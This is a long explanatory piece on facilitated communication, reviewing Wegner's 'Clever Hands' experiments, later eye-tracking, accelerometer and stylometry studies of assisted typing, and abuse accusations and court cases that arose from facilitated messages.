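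The objection about size is only partly convincing. Kezuka showed that a small pull is enough to select a letter, and a paragraph is a long series of letters. But that doesn't explain how someone can compose a paragraph without noticing, which is the question Wegner and colleagues investigated.

They suggested that facilitators choose letters by the same mental processes they would use for their own typing, and that the mistake comes in a separate judgement about who did the typing. People have to infer whether an action is theirs from clues such as whose body moved, what they felt in their muscles, and whether they had thought of the action just beforehand. When two hands move together, it is hard to see who is moving. Muscle sensations are faint, and what people see or hear easily overrides them. The facilitator may well have thought of the word before it appeared, but that is weak evidence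 of having typed it if the typist could have been thinking of it too.

People can also make the opposite mistake and feel some control over movements that someone else makes. In *Vicarious Agency* (2004), Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman had participants look in a mirror while a person hidden behind them reached forward, so that the other person's arms appeared where their own should be. Participants who heard each movement announced in advance rated their control over the arms at 3.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.1 for those who heard nothing. The announcements did not significantly change how much the arms felt like their own. The effect was modest, but it suggests that a sense of authorship depends partly on thinking of an action shortly before it happens.

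*Clever Hands* splits facilitated communication into two steps. In action production, a proxy's own knowledge shapes an answer that the proxy is trying not to influence. In action projection, the proxy credits the represented person with an answer the proxy produced. The paper's five experiments measured these steps separately.

### Trying to answer at random

Facilitators are supposed to keep their own knowledge out of the typing. The first two experiments tested whether people can do this when they are alone, so nobody else could be the author.

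In Experiment 1, 64 Harvard undergraduates listened to 28 yes-or-no questions. Twenty were very easy, such as whether a triangle has three sides, and eight were very hard, such as whether Alfred Hitchcock ate meat. The students were told to answer as randomly as possible. Random answers should be right about half the time. The students got 54% of the hard questions right, but 82% of the easy ones.

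Harvard students might be unusually reluctant to give wrong answers, so the researchers also paid people waiting for trains at Boston's South Station to take part. They answered even less randomly, getting 90% of the easy questions right. Another 16 people first discussed randomness for five minutes and heard a suggestion to flip an imaginary coin for each question. They still got 64% of the easy questions right, compared with 48% of the hard ones.

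The students did notice some of this. They guessed that they had answered 70% of all the questions correctly, close to the true figure of 74%, and those who scored higher generally knew it. Polito (2018), in *Hypnosis and automatic behaviours*, recalls that the original participants believed they were very close to chance, but the 70% reported in the original paper is well above chance. Experiment 1 is better evidence that people can't easily put their knowledge aside than that they don't notice using it.

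In Experiment 2, some of the 60 students heard that those who answered most randomly could win $50. Overall, the students got 65% of the easy questions right, and neither the prize nor a two-second time limit made a significant difference. The prize did affect how random students thought their answers were. Those competing for it estimated that they had got 52% of all the questions right, which would be almost perfectly random, but they had got 64% right. Students not offered the prize estimated 57% and got 60%. If proxies are like these students, giving them a strong reason to keep their own views out of their answers could make them more confident that they had done so without making them better at it.

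### Reading somebody else's fingers

The other three experiments added a partner. In Experiment 3, each of 19 University of Virginia students placed two fingers on keys marked "yes" and "no", and a confederate posing as a fellow student rested two fingers on top of the student's. The experimenter told the student not to answer the questions, but to feel for unconscious movements in the partner's fingers and press whichever key the partner wanted. Through headphones, the student heard 50 questions, while the confederate heard only the question numbers and a prompt to answer.

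The students got 87% of the easy questions right. On average, they credited the confederate with 36% of the influence over the answers. The confederate actually had no influence, but none of the students chose zero, and six of the 19 credited the confederate with more than half.

Experiment 4 tested whether belief in FC was responsible. The researchers cut two short films from the Frontline documentary *Prisoners of Silence*, one presenting FC as a widely accepted innovation and the other debunking it. Among the 66 students, those who saw the favourable film attributed 41% of the influence to the confederate, compared with 24% for those who saw the debunking film. The films had no significant effect on the share of easy questions the students got right, which averaged 82%. Students who saw the favourable film were also more inclined to say they had felt a pulse in the partner's finger just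 before they responded. A real pulse could not have carried an answer, because the confederate hadn't heard the question.

The debunking didn't eliminate the credit, but the experimenter had also told those students that FC might still work with non-disabled people, so they had some reason to keep an open mind.

Half of the students in Experiment 4 were also told that their partner's questions were too quiet for the partner to hear consciously. The researchers wanted to know whether students gave right answers to avoid making the partner look stupid. If so, they should have given fewer right answers when they thought the partner couldn't tell what the question was, but they gave just as many.

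In Experiment 5, 39 of the 70 students didn't touch their partner. The experimenter asked them to empathise by imagining being the other person answering the questions. They got 94% of the easy questions right and credited the partner with 32% of the influence on their answers. Students whose partners touched their fingers got 92% right and credited the partner with 43%. The difference in credit fell just short of statistical significance, so touch may strengthen the illusion, but people credit somebody else with their own answers even without it. Of the five experiments, this one is closest to what relatives and annotators do, since they too have to imagine another person's answer.

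The high scores in these three experiments are weaker evidence for action production than they seem. The experimenter asked for a "best guess" at what a fellow student would answer, and using one's own knowledge is a sensible way to make that guess, since almost any student would answer that a triangle has three sides. In Experiments 3 and 4, students who assumed that the partner knew the easy answers did get more of them right. The first two experiments provide better evidence because the students had nobody's answers to predict.

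The evidence for action projection is stronger because the confederate contributed nothing. But some students in the empathy condition may have rated the other person's influence above zero just because they had been thinking about that person. The pulses are harder to explain this way.

### What a feeling of relaying is worth

Wegner's team found no reliable link between how much students relied on their own knowledge, measured by their scores on the easy questions, and how much credit they gave their partner. The correlations in Experiments 3, 4 and 5 were −.16, −.01 and −.16, none of them distinguishable from zero. These results give no clear evidence that a facilitator can tell whether she is the author by asking herself how strongly she felt the typist move.

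The researchers concluded that producing a response and attributing it to the partner are separate processes. In Experiment 3, students who believed more strongly that facilitated communication (FC) works tended to give the partner more credit (r = .80). So a facilitator's certainty that she only steadied the hand may mostly reflect her faith in FC.

These correlations are not very strong evidence on their own. Most students got nearly all the easy questions right, so their scores varied little. They also rated influence over all 50 questions, half of which were personal ones such as "Are you a vegetarian?", while the score covered only the 20 easy facts. Pooling the three experiments gives a correlation of about −.10, with a 95% interval from roughly −.25 to .07, so the feeling might be slightly informative.

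The evidence from the films is more convincing. The partner never had any real influence in Experiment 4, yet the students' ratings of that influence ranged from 0 to 86%, and 15 minutes of television shifted the average by 17 points.

*Clever Hands* had no condition in which the partner actually contributed, so it can't show whether people would have noticed the difference. Hughes and Gooding (2025), in *ERP correlates of agency processing in joint action*, ran a preregistered experiment that partly addresses this. A participant and a researcher held opposite sides of a planchette hidden under a cloth. Moving the planchette steered a picture on a screen, and the picture's final position determined whether a tone played. After each trial, the participant rated how far they, rather than their partner, were responsible.

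Participants felt most responsible when they knew they were moving the planchette alone, and least when they only held on while the researcher moved it. Their ratings fell in between when they believed the movement was shared, even in trials where the researcher never touched the planchette. The feeling of authorship therefore partly reflects who is doing the moving, so a facilitator would probably notice if a typist were dragging her hand around the keyboard. But merely believing that a partner is helping makes people feel less responsible for movements that are entirely their own.

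In a ScienceNordic story that Medical Xpress republished as *Ouija board study highlights ineffective treatment for autism* (2018), Marc Andersen, who studies Ouija boards, said that part of what goes wrong in FC could be that the brain damps down sensations people cause themselves. This damping is why a bag of sweets seems quieter when you rustle it yourself than when somebody else does. Hughes and Gooding's brain recordings give the idea mixed support. Damping should shrink the peak of the early response to the tone, but the peak was about the same in every condition. The first part of that response did differ between solo and shared trials. Hughes and Gooding also measured responses to a sound, whereas a facilitator would mainly have to notice the movement of her own hand.

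### How yes and no become a paragraph

Wegner's team admitted that pressing one of two keys is very different from typing an essay, but pointed out that a long message consists of many small decisions. Facilitators report that they sometimes type the first letters of a word to get the typist started, or finish a phrase once they see how it will end.

In *Predictive minds in Ouija board sessions*, Andersen, Nielbo and colleagues (2018) put eye trackers on 20 pairs of enthusiasts at a Ouija conference in the United States and recorded whether they looked at each letter before the planchette reached it. The players looked ahead less often in a normal session than when the researchers asked them to spell BALTIMORE on purpose, which fits with their feeling that they weren't choosing the letters. But in answers that made sense, their chance of looking ahead rose by about 5% with each letter.

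Andersen's team think the opening letters arrive more or less at random, and that each one reduces the number of words that would fit until the players can guess the ending and unknowingly steer toward it. One pair asked for a first name and got HENRY, and either player could have guessed the ending after HEN. The process often fails, and 76 of the 143 Ouija answers in the analysis were meaningless, such as STACW.

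A facilitator has more control over the message than a Ouija player. In 1993 the behaviour analyst Genae Hall listed some of a facilitator's tasks, including positioning the arm, keeping up a rhythm, pulling the hand back after each letter and pulling it away from obvious errors. She thought that someone so busy could easily fail to notice her own part in the typing. The last task seems especially important, because a facilitator must already have some idea of the word to decide which letters are errors. She can therefore shape a sentence just by rejecting letters, while feeling that she has added nothing.

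People may know more than they realise. This matters because many facilitators, like Julie Hunt, have found it persuasive when a typist produced something the facilitators didn't think they knew. *What's The Spooky Science Behind The Ouija Board?*, in Discover, describes an experiment in which blindfolded participants answered trivia questions with a planchette, unaware that their partner had let go. On questions where they thought they were only guessing, they were right more often with the board than when they answered for themselves. The researchers, who published the work as *Expression of nonconscious knowledge via ideomotor actions* (2012), had asked whether movements people don't realise they are making could express knowledge they can't consciously recall. If so, a typed message could contain a fact that the facilitator once heard and has forgotten, but only by luck one that she had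 never come across.

### Whether people can keep their knowledge out

Wegner and his co-authors called the tendency to answer correctly "uncontrolled and uncontrollable", at least in their data. They acknowledged that this claim was weak because it relied on null results. The students may have been unable to stop themselves, or the experimenters may not have found the right way to help them.

Sparrow and Wegner (2006), in *Unpriming*, found a way to get students to answer easy questions at random. They showed students each question twice, and asked for the correct answer the first time and a random one the second. The random answers were right 49% of the time, as expected by chance. Students who saw each question once and were asked to answer at random got 58% right.

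The next four experiments narrowed down what was helping:

- Answering each question at random twice didn't help. The second answers were still right 66% of the time.
- Showing students the correct answer on the screen made no difference (59%, the same as for students who saw nothing), and showing them the wrong answer made things worse (70%).
- Pressing the correct answer privately on the underside of the table did help (51%).
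- Answering a different set of questions correctly beforehand made no significant difference (57% against 61%).

People apparently have to express their own answer to a particular question before they can set it aside. A proxy could likewise write down their own preference first and then the represented person's, although Sparrow and Wegner tested only whether people could answer factual questions at random.

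Their results also raise doubts about the size of the original effect. In the five *Unpriming* experiments, students who simply tried to answer at random got between 58% and 69% of the easy questions right, well below the 82% in the first *Clever Hands* experiment. The instructions may partly explain the difference. The original students had to produce a random sequence, and because the right answers formed no obvious pattern, a student who answered everything correctly might have thought the sequence was random. Sparrow and Wegner told people to flip a mental coin for each question, which is harder to misunderstand. But students in the second *Clever Hands* experiment got only 65% right with the original wording, so presenting the questions on a computer may also have mattered.

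Other laboratories have replicated the basic finding. In *Can we ignore our own knowledge?*, Dunham and Mansfield (2010) asked students to restate the instructions in their own words and excluded nine who had misunderstood them. The rest averaged 82.5% on the easy questions. Most of them answered nearly everything correctly, while others scored close to chance. Dunham and Mansfield suspected that the two groups were using different strategies and wondered whether people could learn the better one.

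In *Hypnotic Clever Hands*, Polito, Barnier and Connors (2018) repeated the task with 60 people who were highly responsive to hypnosis, then used hypnotic suggestions modelled on clinical delusions. A suggestion based on "alien control", the delusion that an outside force is moving one's body, brought the answers closer to random. A suggestion based on "thought insertion", the delusion that someone else is putting thoughts into one's head, led to even more correct answers, although the participants still believed they were responding randomly. Hypnotising proxies isn't a practical safeguard, but the results are further evidence that how people produce actions can change under some conditions.

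### From facts to preferences

Nearly all these participants were students who had just met their partners, whereas facilitators may know a typist for years, care a great deal about them and watch fluent sentences appear every day. The students in Wegner's experiments never learned whether an answer was right, and his team expected the kind of feedback facilitators get to strengthen projection. Burgess's results fit that prediction, since most of the students gave the confederate all the credit, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to be sure why.

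Some evidence comes from real facilitators. *Articles about the Ideomotor Response and FC*, an annotated list on the critics' website, includes a 1998 classroom study by Kerrin and colleagues. The autistic students in the study answered more accurately when their facilitator, a speech-language pathologist, could see the material, although she didn't think she was influencing them.

Extending these findings from facts to preferences is a bigger leap, because preferences differ between people. A triangle has three sides for everyone, so a student who answers from their own knowledge also gives the answer their partner would have given, but a proxy who answers from their own preference may give the wrong one. A preference could probably slip into an answer in the same way as a fact, and perhaps more easily, since there is often no obvious error to catch. The *Clever Hands* experiments didn't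 test this, though their personal questions would have allowed it. The researchers could have asked the students whether they were vegetarians themselves, then checked whether the vegetarians tended to "feel" a yes in their partner's fingers.

Wegner and his co-authors nevertheless thought the same confusion might be common in everyday life. For example, a parent who helps a child put on mittens may think the child did it, and be puzzled the next day when the child can't. They also suggested that political leaders may behave autocratically while sincerely believing that they are slaves to the "will of the people". They had no data on parents or politicians. Testing the idea on politicians would require finding out what voters wanted without relying on the politicians' own accounts.

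## Eye movements, hand movements and writing style as evidence

The partner in Wegner's experiments had nothing to say, but a real typist might. Supporters of assisted typing have looked for signs of the typist's own choices in eye movements, which hand moves first, and writing style. None of these studies hid information from the facilitator the way a blind test does, but they do record what the disabled person was doing while the letters appeared, which typed text can't show.

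### Where letterboard users look

*Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* (Jaswal, Wayne and Golino, 2020) studied nine nonspeaking autistic people aged 14 to 26, who wore eye-tracking glasses while they answered questions on a letterboard. All nine had at least two years' practice, and staff at the centre they attended considered them skilled. The same familiar assistant read each participant a lesson about either the corpse flower or the Polynesian discovery of Hawaii, asked 24 questions along the way, and held up a laminated sheet of letters without touching the participant. The questions ranged from simple ones, such as "Spell 'decade'", to open-ended ones. When asked about something he had to wait for, one participant spelled "I feel like world is waiting on me not the other way around".

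Coders recorded, frame by frame, which letter the finger touched and where the eyes were. On average, 94% of the letters fitted the word being spelled. Within words, participants typically reached the next letter about a second after leaving the last one. They looked at 71% of the correct letters before pointing to them, usually about half a second earlier. Individual rates ranged from 32% to 99%, and every participant's rate was higher than a simulation of random glances produced. Six of the nine never looked at the assistant while spelling.

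It matters that the coders in the 2020 study read the letters off the video, because a helper may voice words that the user didn't spell. According to jkancir's *The Plastic Letter Board*, the journalist Daniel Engber slowed down television footage of Woody Brown, a letterboard user whose novel became a bestseller in 2026. While Brown's mother voiced "Without her, there is no me", his finger appeared to tap "Wdeha brjum", though television footage is a rough guide to where a finger lands. Nobody can object to the 2020 study on the grounds of such a mismatch, because its participants did point to the letters of English words.

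Jaswal's team thought it unlikely that the assistant had cued the participants. For each letter, she would have had to signal one of 26 options, and the participant would have had to notice the signal, decode it and move. That should be slow and full of mistakes. Like fluent typists, the participants also slowed down before the first letter of a new word, as people do when planning what to type, and were quicker with common pairs of letters. For example, "nt" is more common in English than "tn", although the distance on the board is the same.

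John Damaio, who teaches occupational therapy at Pace University, told The Transmitter that he doesn't know why people don't accept Jaswal's recent work as proof of authorship. The main reason is that the assistant held the board and knew many of the answers. She had just read the lesson aloud, and 13 or 14 of the 24 questions asked for a dictated word or a fact with one right answer. Beals (2021) disputed the conclusion in *A recent eye-tracking study fails to reveal agency in assisted autistic communication*. *Critiques of Pro FC Articles*, a page on the FC critics' website, lists detailed objections. One is that small movements of a hand-held board could have guided the participants' eyes as well as their fingers.

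Even if the board did guide participants, they would still have looked before pointing, because people normally look where they are about to point. The gaze data make it unlikely that participants simply held out a finger while the assistant moved letters under it, but they don't show why participants looked at one letter rather than another.

The argument from speed works only if each letter needs its own cue. But someone who has spent years spelling on a board could probably finish SUNFLOWER unaided after the first five letters. Cues would matter most at the start of a word, where the next letter is hardest to predict, and that is where the participants slowed down. Practice would also make them quicker with common letter pairs, whoever chose the words. Both patterns would therefore appear whether the participants were spelling their own thoughts or were practised spellers being cued at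 the start of each word.

The cueing explanation has a gap too, because *Critiques of Pro FC Articles* raises the possibility of board movements without measuring any. Each participant had at least one run of more than 20 correct letters, and it would be very hard to steer someone through that by unknowingly tilting a sheet of paper. The assistant did influence some answers in more obvious ways. Jaswal and colleagues report that she sometimes redirected participants who seemed to lose their train of thought, or said a word aloud before they had finished it. The researchers compare this to ordinary conversation, in which people often complete each other's sentences.

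In Jaswal Lab's *Video Abstract, Summary and FAQs*, the researchers call the study an "existence proof" that some people can convey their own thoughts with a letterboard. They accept that an assistant could influence a speller, and recommend reducing the assistant's role until nobody holds the board. Putting the board on a stand in 2020 would have answered the objection about board movements, and using an assistant who hadn't heard the questions would have answered most of the other objections.

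### Spelling without a helper

In a 2024 study, Jaswal, Andrew Lampi and Kayden Stockwell tested literacy without an assistant. Thirty-one nonspeaking autistic teenagers and adults played a tablet game modelled on Whac-a-Mole, tapping letters that lit up one at a time. Nobody held the tablet or touched the player. In some rounds, the experimenter first said a sentence, such as "I should water the backyard today", and the letters lit up in the order that spelled it. A player who can spell should be able to predict the next letter and reach it sooner.

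According to *Jaswal et al. (2024)*, 16 of the 31 tapped faster in these rounds than when the sequence was meaningless. That is five times as many as earlier estimates of such people's abilities would predict, according to the University of Virginia press release *Study Reveals Unexpected Literacy in Autistic People Who Cannot Speak*.

The taps were clearly the players' own, which makes them better evidence of the players' abilities than anything they spelled with an assistant. It is less clear whether the taps show literacy. *Illusions of literacy in nonspeaking autistic people*, a post on the critics' website, points out that 29 of the players had used letterboards for at least two years. They could have learned which letters tend to follow which without knowing what the words meant. Jaswal's team thought they had ruled this out, because players weren't quicker with common letter pairs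 when the sentences ran backward. The post counters that backward English looks so unlike English that an experienced speller would stop trying to predict the next letter.

As a useful control, the same post suggests lighting up the letters of a sentence without saying it first. Players who were turning speech into spelling would slow down, while those relying on letter patterns would be just as fast as before. Turning speech into spelling is a real part of literacy, even if it falls short of understanding a written instruction.

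Jaswal has said that the literacy study was not meant to authenticate any method of communication. The study might weaken his earlier argument from speed, since people who can predict the next letter need fewer cues.

A 2025 experiment came closer to a blind test. Nineteen people who used letterboards or keyboards wore headsets and spelled by grabbing virtual cubes with letters on them. Their caregivers could see and encourage them, but saw the letters in a different order, which made it hard to steer anyone toward a particular cube. *Can Jaswal’s “LetterBoxes” substitute for letterboards?*, a hostile review on the critics' website, reports that spelling accuracy averaged 91% and that 14 of the 19 gave valid answers to at least four of five questions, such as "What is your favourite colour?"

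The reviewer admits that they can't explain how those 14 did it, but suggests that they had memorised links between familiar questions and particular strings of letters. That could explain "blue" as a favourite colour, an answer nobody can check. It less naturally explains how participants spelled dictated words, unless they had memorised those too. The experiment is good evidence that some letterboard users can spell short, common words without anyone showing them the letters. Researchers could easily use the same equipment for a blind test by asking about a picture that the caregiver hasn't seen.

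### Whose finger moves first

In traditional FC the facilitator touches the typist, so researchers can measure both people's movements. In *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* (2021), Faure, Legou and Gepner studied B.L., a deaf and autistic 17-year-old in France, and the teacher who facilitated for him. By himself he could type about 50 words, including the names of relatives, cartoon characters and makes of car, but he typed sentences only with his teacher's support.

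The researchers strapped an accelerometer, a small sensor that detects changes in speed, to each person's index finger. They compared typing with the teacher's hand over B.L.'s, with her holding his sleeve, with her supporting his elbow, and with no support.

| Support | B.L.'s finger accelerated first | Keystrokes per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over hand | 83% | 33 |
| Sleeve | 68% | 26 |
| Elbow | 55% | 15 |
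| None | Not applicable | 40 |

When the teacher supported B.L.'s elbow, her finger made no detectable movement in 43% of cases. There was often nothing to compare, so the falling percentages don't mean that she took over. Faure and colleagues concluded that B.L. was the author, or at least a co-author, of the messages.

They analysed only about a minute of typing for each kind of support, chosen because it seemed typical. But even a longer recording would not show who chose the letters, because the person who moves first need not be the one who chooses. Suppose one person slides a finger along a row of keys, and another rests a hand on top and presses when the finger reaches the right key. The second person chooses every letter, even though the first always moves first. Kezuka measured something similar when J's mother kept her daughter's finger from leaving the correct key.

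The sensors could also miss some kinds of influence. Steady pressure that B.L.'s arm resisted would produce no acceleration, and Faure's team accept that small muscle movements in the arms could have passed between the two people undetected. The analysis of each keystroke covered only the period from half a second before it to one second after, and at 33 keystrokes a minute there was time for a nudge earlier than that.

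B.L.'s solo typing casts some doubt on the theory that he needed help with his movements. He typed fastest, and without errors, when nobody was touching him. The researchers' explanation, that he was typing words he knew well, is plausible, but it means that difficulty with movement doesn't seem to be what stopped him from typing sentences alone. His teacher also asked the questions during the sessions, so she knew what a sensible answer would look like. Having someone else ask them out of her hearing would have been more informative than any sensor data.

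### A style for each typist

In *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text written*, Nicoli, Pavon and colleagues (2023) examined finished texts for evidence of who wrote them. They collected about 565,000 words that 17 people had typed with facilitators at two Italian centres, in most cases over many years. They reasoned that if facilitators were the only writers, one facilitator's texts should not group by which of the 17 people was typing with them.

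They tested this with stylometry, the statistical comparison of writing styles. Their software counted the 1,000 most common words, and separately the most common three-letter sequences, then measured how similar the texts were. In the first study, they split each typist's work with a single facilitator in half. The two halves were almost always each other's closest match.

The second study used ten people who had typed with more than one facilitator. Their texts grouped mainly by facilitator, but the typist also made a difference. In one analysis, the researchers linked similar texts and added up the links' strengths. Pairs that shared a facilitator accounted for 69% of the total, pairs that shared a typist for 27%, and pairs that shared neither for 4%. There were more links between texts that shared a facilitator, but links between texts that shared a typist were almost as strong on average.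 Nicoli and colleagues concluded that the facilitator "moulds rather than wholly constructs the typed text".

This would follow if each facilitator had only one style, but people write differently depending on whom they are writing for. A facilitator who thinks of one typist as melancholy and another as playful might well give them different vocabularies. Subject matter is another possible explanation. The researchers removed the names of typists and facilitators, but a typist's family, health and hobbies will come up repeatedly, whoever is choosing the words.

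Nicoli's team considered whether facilitators could be imitating a different style for each typist. They thought this very unlikely, since one facilitator would have to maintain as many as ten distinct styles. A second facilitator would also have to copy the typist's habits from earlier texts without copying the first facilitator's. This argument is reasonable against deliberate forgery, but it is less convincing against the ordinary adjustments people make without trying, and it doesn't address shared subject matter.

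In a better control, facilitators would write a few pages on behalf of each of their typists, with the typist out of the room. If those pages also grouped by typist, the grouping in the original texts would not be evidence that the typists had contributed anything.

At least one writing habit in the texts clearly varied with the facilitator. The Italian word for "yes" is "sì", but many people leave off the accent in casual writing. The same typists consistently included it with one facilitator and omitted it with another. The facilitators may have corrected the files afterwards, and the researchers had no way to check.

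### Combining the measurements with a blind test

Nicoli's team say that stylometry can't determine whose thoughts a text expresses. Gaze and hand-movement data have the same limitation, because they could look much the same whether the facilitator or the typist chose the words.

| Observation | If the typist chose the words | If the facilitator chose the words |
|---|---|---|
| The typist looks at a letter before pointing | The typist finds the letter they have in mind | The typist looks where the cue leads, then points |
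| The typist's finger moves first | The typist sets off toward a chosen key | The typist sets off and the facilitator steers or stops the finger |
| Each typist's texts have their own style | The typist has favourite words and phrases | The facilitator adapts to the typist, or the subjects differ |
| The answer names a picture only the typist saw | Expected | Only by luck |
| The answer names a picture only the facilitator saw | Only by luck | Expected |

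Eye movements, hand movements and writing style can show that the typist took part in producing a message. This doesn't contradict a blind test showing that the information in the message came from the facilitator, since a typist can look at the keys, start each movement and still spell the facilitator's word.

An experimenter could combine eye tracking with mismatched trials, in which the typist sees, for example, a cup and the facilitator sees a key. If the typist's eyes go to C, U and P ahead of the finger and the answer is CUP, both the eye movements and the answer point to the typist as the author. The same result over several trials with different pictures should convince any reasonable critic that this person can write their own messages. If the eyes go to K, E and Y ahead of the finger, then looking first is compatible with facilitator control, and the 2020 result becomes much weaker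 evidence of authorship. It would be more disturbing if the eyes went to C while the finger landed on K, because that would suggest that the typist knew the answer and was being overruled.

### What co-authorship would mean

Faure's and Nicoli's teams both favour co-authorship, but that can cover very different contributions. B.L. may have supplied much of the movement, and the Italian typists may have supplied some of the vocabulary. Neither contribution amounts to deciding what the message says, which is what matters when people use it as evidence of the typist's preferences. If a typist contributes an unusual adverb to a sentence about moving house, but the wish to move is the facilitator's, the sentence expresses the facilitator's preference.

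A typist who shared control over the content should convey some of their own information in a blind test. None of the typists at O.D. Heck clearly did so. Other pairs could still be co-authoring in this way, but a blind test can check whether they are.

Nicoli and colleagues argue that writing together is valuable even for people who will never type alone, because it gives them a way to take part in language. It may well be worthwhile as an activity, but they concede that co-authorship does not guarantee that a message reflects the disabled person's intention. This matters far more for a consent form than for a poem written for pleasure.

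### People who later type alone

Critics who present their findings are likely to be asked about people who used assisted methods and now type independently. According to *ASHA 2025*, when researchers described their latest review of letterboard methods at a 2025 meeting, the first questioner asked about Jordyn Zimmerman and Danny Whitty. Jaswal Lab cites Zimmerman and Hari Srinivasan as nonspeaking autistic people who type independently, and adds that they learned in different ways. In the review of the virtual cubes on their website, the critics accept that a few such people exist but say that none of them started with FC or a letterboard method.

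Part of this disagreement is about what counts as independent typing. The trailer for *Autism Is a World*, a 2005 documentary featuring Sue Rubin, showed her typing on a keyboard that someone else was holding up. In *What's wrong with thinking that FC works for some people?*, a critic recalls suspecting that the person holding the keyboard was controlling the letters, but not seeing enough movement to explain how. Watching a video evidently isn't enough to settle such a case. A clear demonstration would need a keyboard on a table, unrehearsed questions, and nobody who knows the answers within sight or hearing of the typist.

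Someone who could type new messages under those conditions would be the author of those messages, regardless of what had happened in earlier years. Such a case would also refute any claim that nobody who starts with assisted typing can learn to write for themselves, but it wouldn't show that the assistance taught them. To show that, researchers would have to compare people who learned with a facilitator to similar people who practised on an ordinary keyboard, and count those who never became independent as well as those who did.

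Even if someone later learned to type independently, their earlier messages would remain in doubt. A child who writes a birthday card while a parent guides the pencil may grow up to be a good writer, but the parent may still have composed the card. The independent typist could be asked which of the old messages were theirs, and their answer would be worth more than the facilitator's. However, someone who has heard for years that they wrote a particular poem may sincerely believe it.

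Their unaided writing would also provide a sample of the typist's own style, which Nicoli's team didn't have, to compare with the facilitated texts. Comparing the preferences themselves would probably be best. If a man's facilitated messages had said for years that he loved living in the city, and he began asking to leave as soon as he could type alone, he might have changed his mind, but his family would have good reason to wonder whether the earlier preference had been the facilitator's.

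## Accusations, recantations and retracted papers

In 1992 Janyce Boynton, an American speech trainer, was facilitating in Maine for Betsy Wheaton, a 16-year-old autistic girl, when accusations of sexual abuse began to appear in the typed messages. Boynton later learned from a blind test that she had been writing the answers herself.

### The Wheaton family

Accounts differ on whom the messages accused. *How facilitators control words typed in facilitated communication without realizing*, an article in Syracuse University's student newspaper, The Daily Orange, reports that they accused Betsy's parents. *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer, reports that they accused her father and brother. Betsy sometimes hit and scratched during the sessions, and Boynton thought she was acting out what happened at home. Boynton reported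 the accusations, and the state removed Betsy and her brother from the house.

Lawyers in the case asked Howard Shane, the Boston specialist, to find out who was typing. He showed Betsy and Boynton pictures separately, sometimes the same and sometimes different, and asked Betsy to type what she saw. The typed answers were correct only when Boynton had seen the same picture. The test couldn't show what had happened in the Wheatons' house, but Betsy and Boynton had produced the accusations the same way, so the accusations were no longer evidence that anyone had hurt Betsy.

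Boynton soon gave up FC and persuaded the school system to stop using it, but many other facilitators who failed such tests kept practising it. She found it hard to admit that "you went through all that time talking to yourself". In 2012 she published an account of the case, subtitled *Confessions of a former facilitator*. According to The NESS (2012), a sceptics' website, she had earnestly tried to do FC properly and had followed published guidelines for avoiding self-deception.

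Her training had lasted two days and consisted mostly of lectures. She practised on other people at the workshop, all of whom could speak, and left with a certificate. She told The Daily Orange that two things made an accusation more likely. Abuse was already on her mind because she knew that disabled children suffer it about four times as often as other children, and the trainers had said that typists were trusting their facilitators to help them speak out. She said a facilitator comes to feel that she is "the only one this person trusts". When an accusation appeared, she believed it came from Betsy, was horrified, and became still more protective.

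Abuse of disabled children is common enough that some of those whose facilitators type accusations will really have been abused, which is a reason not to dismiss every such case. But the typed message adds nothing to what the facilitator already knew or feared. If she has noticed bruises, she can report them in her own name.

### Other families

Researchers knew of about sixty such cases by 1995, not counting families who settled quietly. In one of the earliest, in Melbourne, a 28-year-old woman seemed to describe incest and rape in messages obtained over nine months by nine facilitators, including Rosemary Crossley. The authorities twice removed her from her home. The facilitators' agreement was weaker corroboration than agreement among nine independent witnesses, because facilitators who had heard the story could all type it. When psychologists tested the woman, she gave meaningful answers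 only if the facilitator knew the question. The guardianship board returned her to her family.

Mistakes in the messages can also suggest who wrote them. In 2007 a father in Michigan spent 80 days in jail after a school aide guided his daughter's hand to type accusations against him. The typed testimony mentioned relatives who didn't exist, rooms the house didn't have, and Christian beliefs in an observant Jewish family. An aide who didn't live there was more likely to make those mistakes than the girl was. When lawyers questioned the girl without the aide, she couldn't tell them the colour of her sweater.

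KFF Health News' *MAHA's Treatments for Autism* adds that the false accusations sometimes targeted fathers and others who doubted the spelling. One would expect this if facilitators were expressing their own resentments, although a child who really could type might also resent a father who refused to believe it was possible.

Some of the accused had themselves believed that the typed messages were genuine. Police arrested a Florida father in 2021. For years he had exchanged typed messages with his autistic daughter, who lived with her mother in Virginia. When an officer showed him a letter in which she accused him of rape, he was at first devastated that she hadn't really been writing to him. He could judge the letter because he knew whether it was true, but a guilty man would have denied it too, so a court needs a test that doesn't rely on the father's word. He spent ten months in custody,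 and the case collapsed before anyone tested who was typing.

In the most extreme case, a mother in New York killed her eight-year-old son in 2010. She believed he had typed, with her support, that he wanted to die. A jury convicted her of manslaughter.

In 2000 an English judge, Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, called FC "dangerous" and said that British courts should not use it either to support allegations of abuse or to dismiss them. A typed statement that nothing happened is no better as evidence than a typed accusation.

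### Consent through a keyboard

Anna Stubblefield, a former head of philosophy at Rutgers University, facilitated for a man in his thirties with cerebral palsy, known as D.J. The state had declared that he had the mental capacity of a toddler. Stubblefield said D.J. had told her through FC that he loved her. She had sexual contact with him and maintained that he had consented, also through FC. His family went to the authorities.

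According to Retraction Watch's *After researcher is convicted of sexual assault, journal retracts her co-author's paper*, a jury convicted Stubblefield in October 2015, and she received a 12-year prison sentence. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2017 because the trial judge had unfairly excluded evidence about FC from her defence. In 2018, without a second trial, she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, aggravated criminal sexual contact, and the court sentenced her to time served.

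The appeal was about Stubblefield's right to show a jury why she believed D.J. could consent, and the appeals court did not find that he had typed anything. Her belief could affect how guilty she was, but it couldn't replace his consent. If the typed words were hers, he hadn't agreed to anything, and asking him again through the keyboard would not have protected him, because she would have supplied that answer too.

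### Facilitators who changed their minds

Few former facilitators have spoken publicly, according to *Interviews with former facilitators*, a page on the FC critics' website. Some of those from the O.D. Heck Center, where Wheeler's team ran its experiment, were among the first. They described in the 1993 Frontline documentary how the results had devastated them. Boynton followed their example, but she is now cutting back on public appearances about her experience, which was more than thirty years ago.

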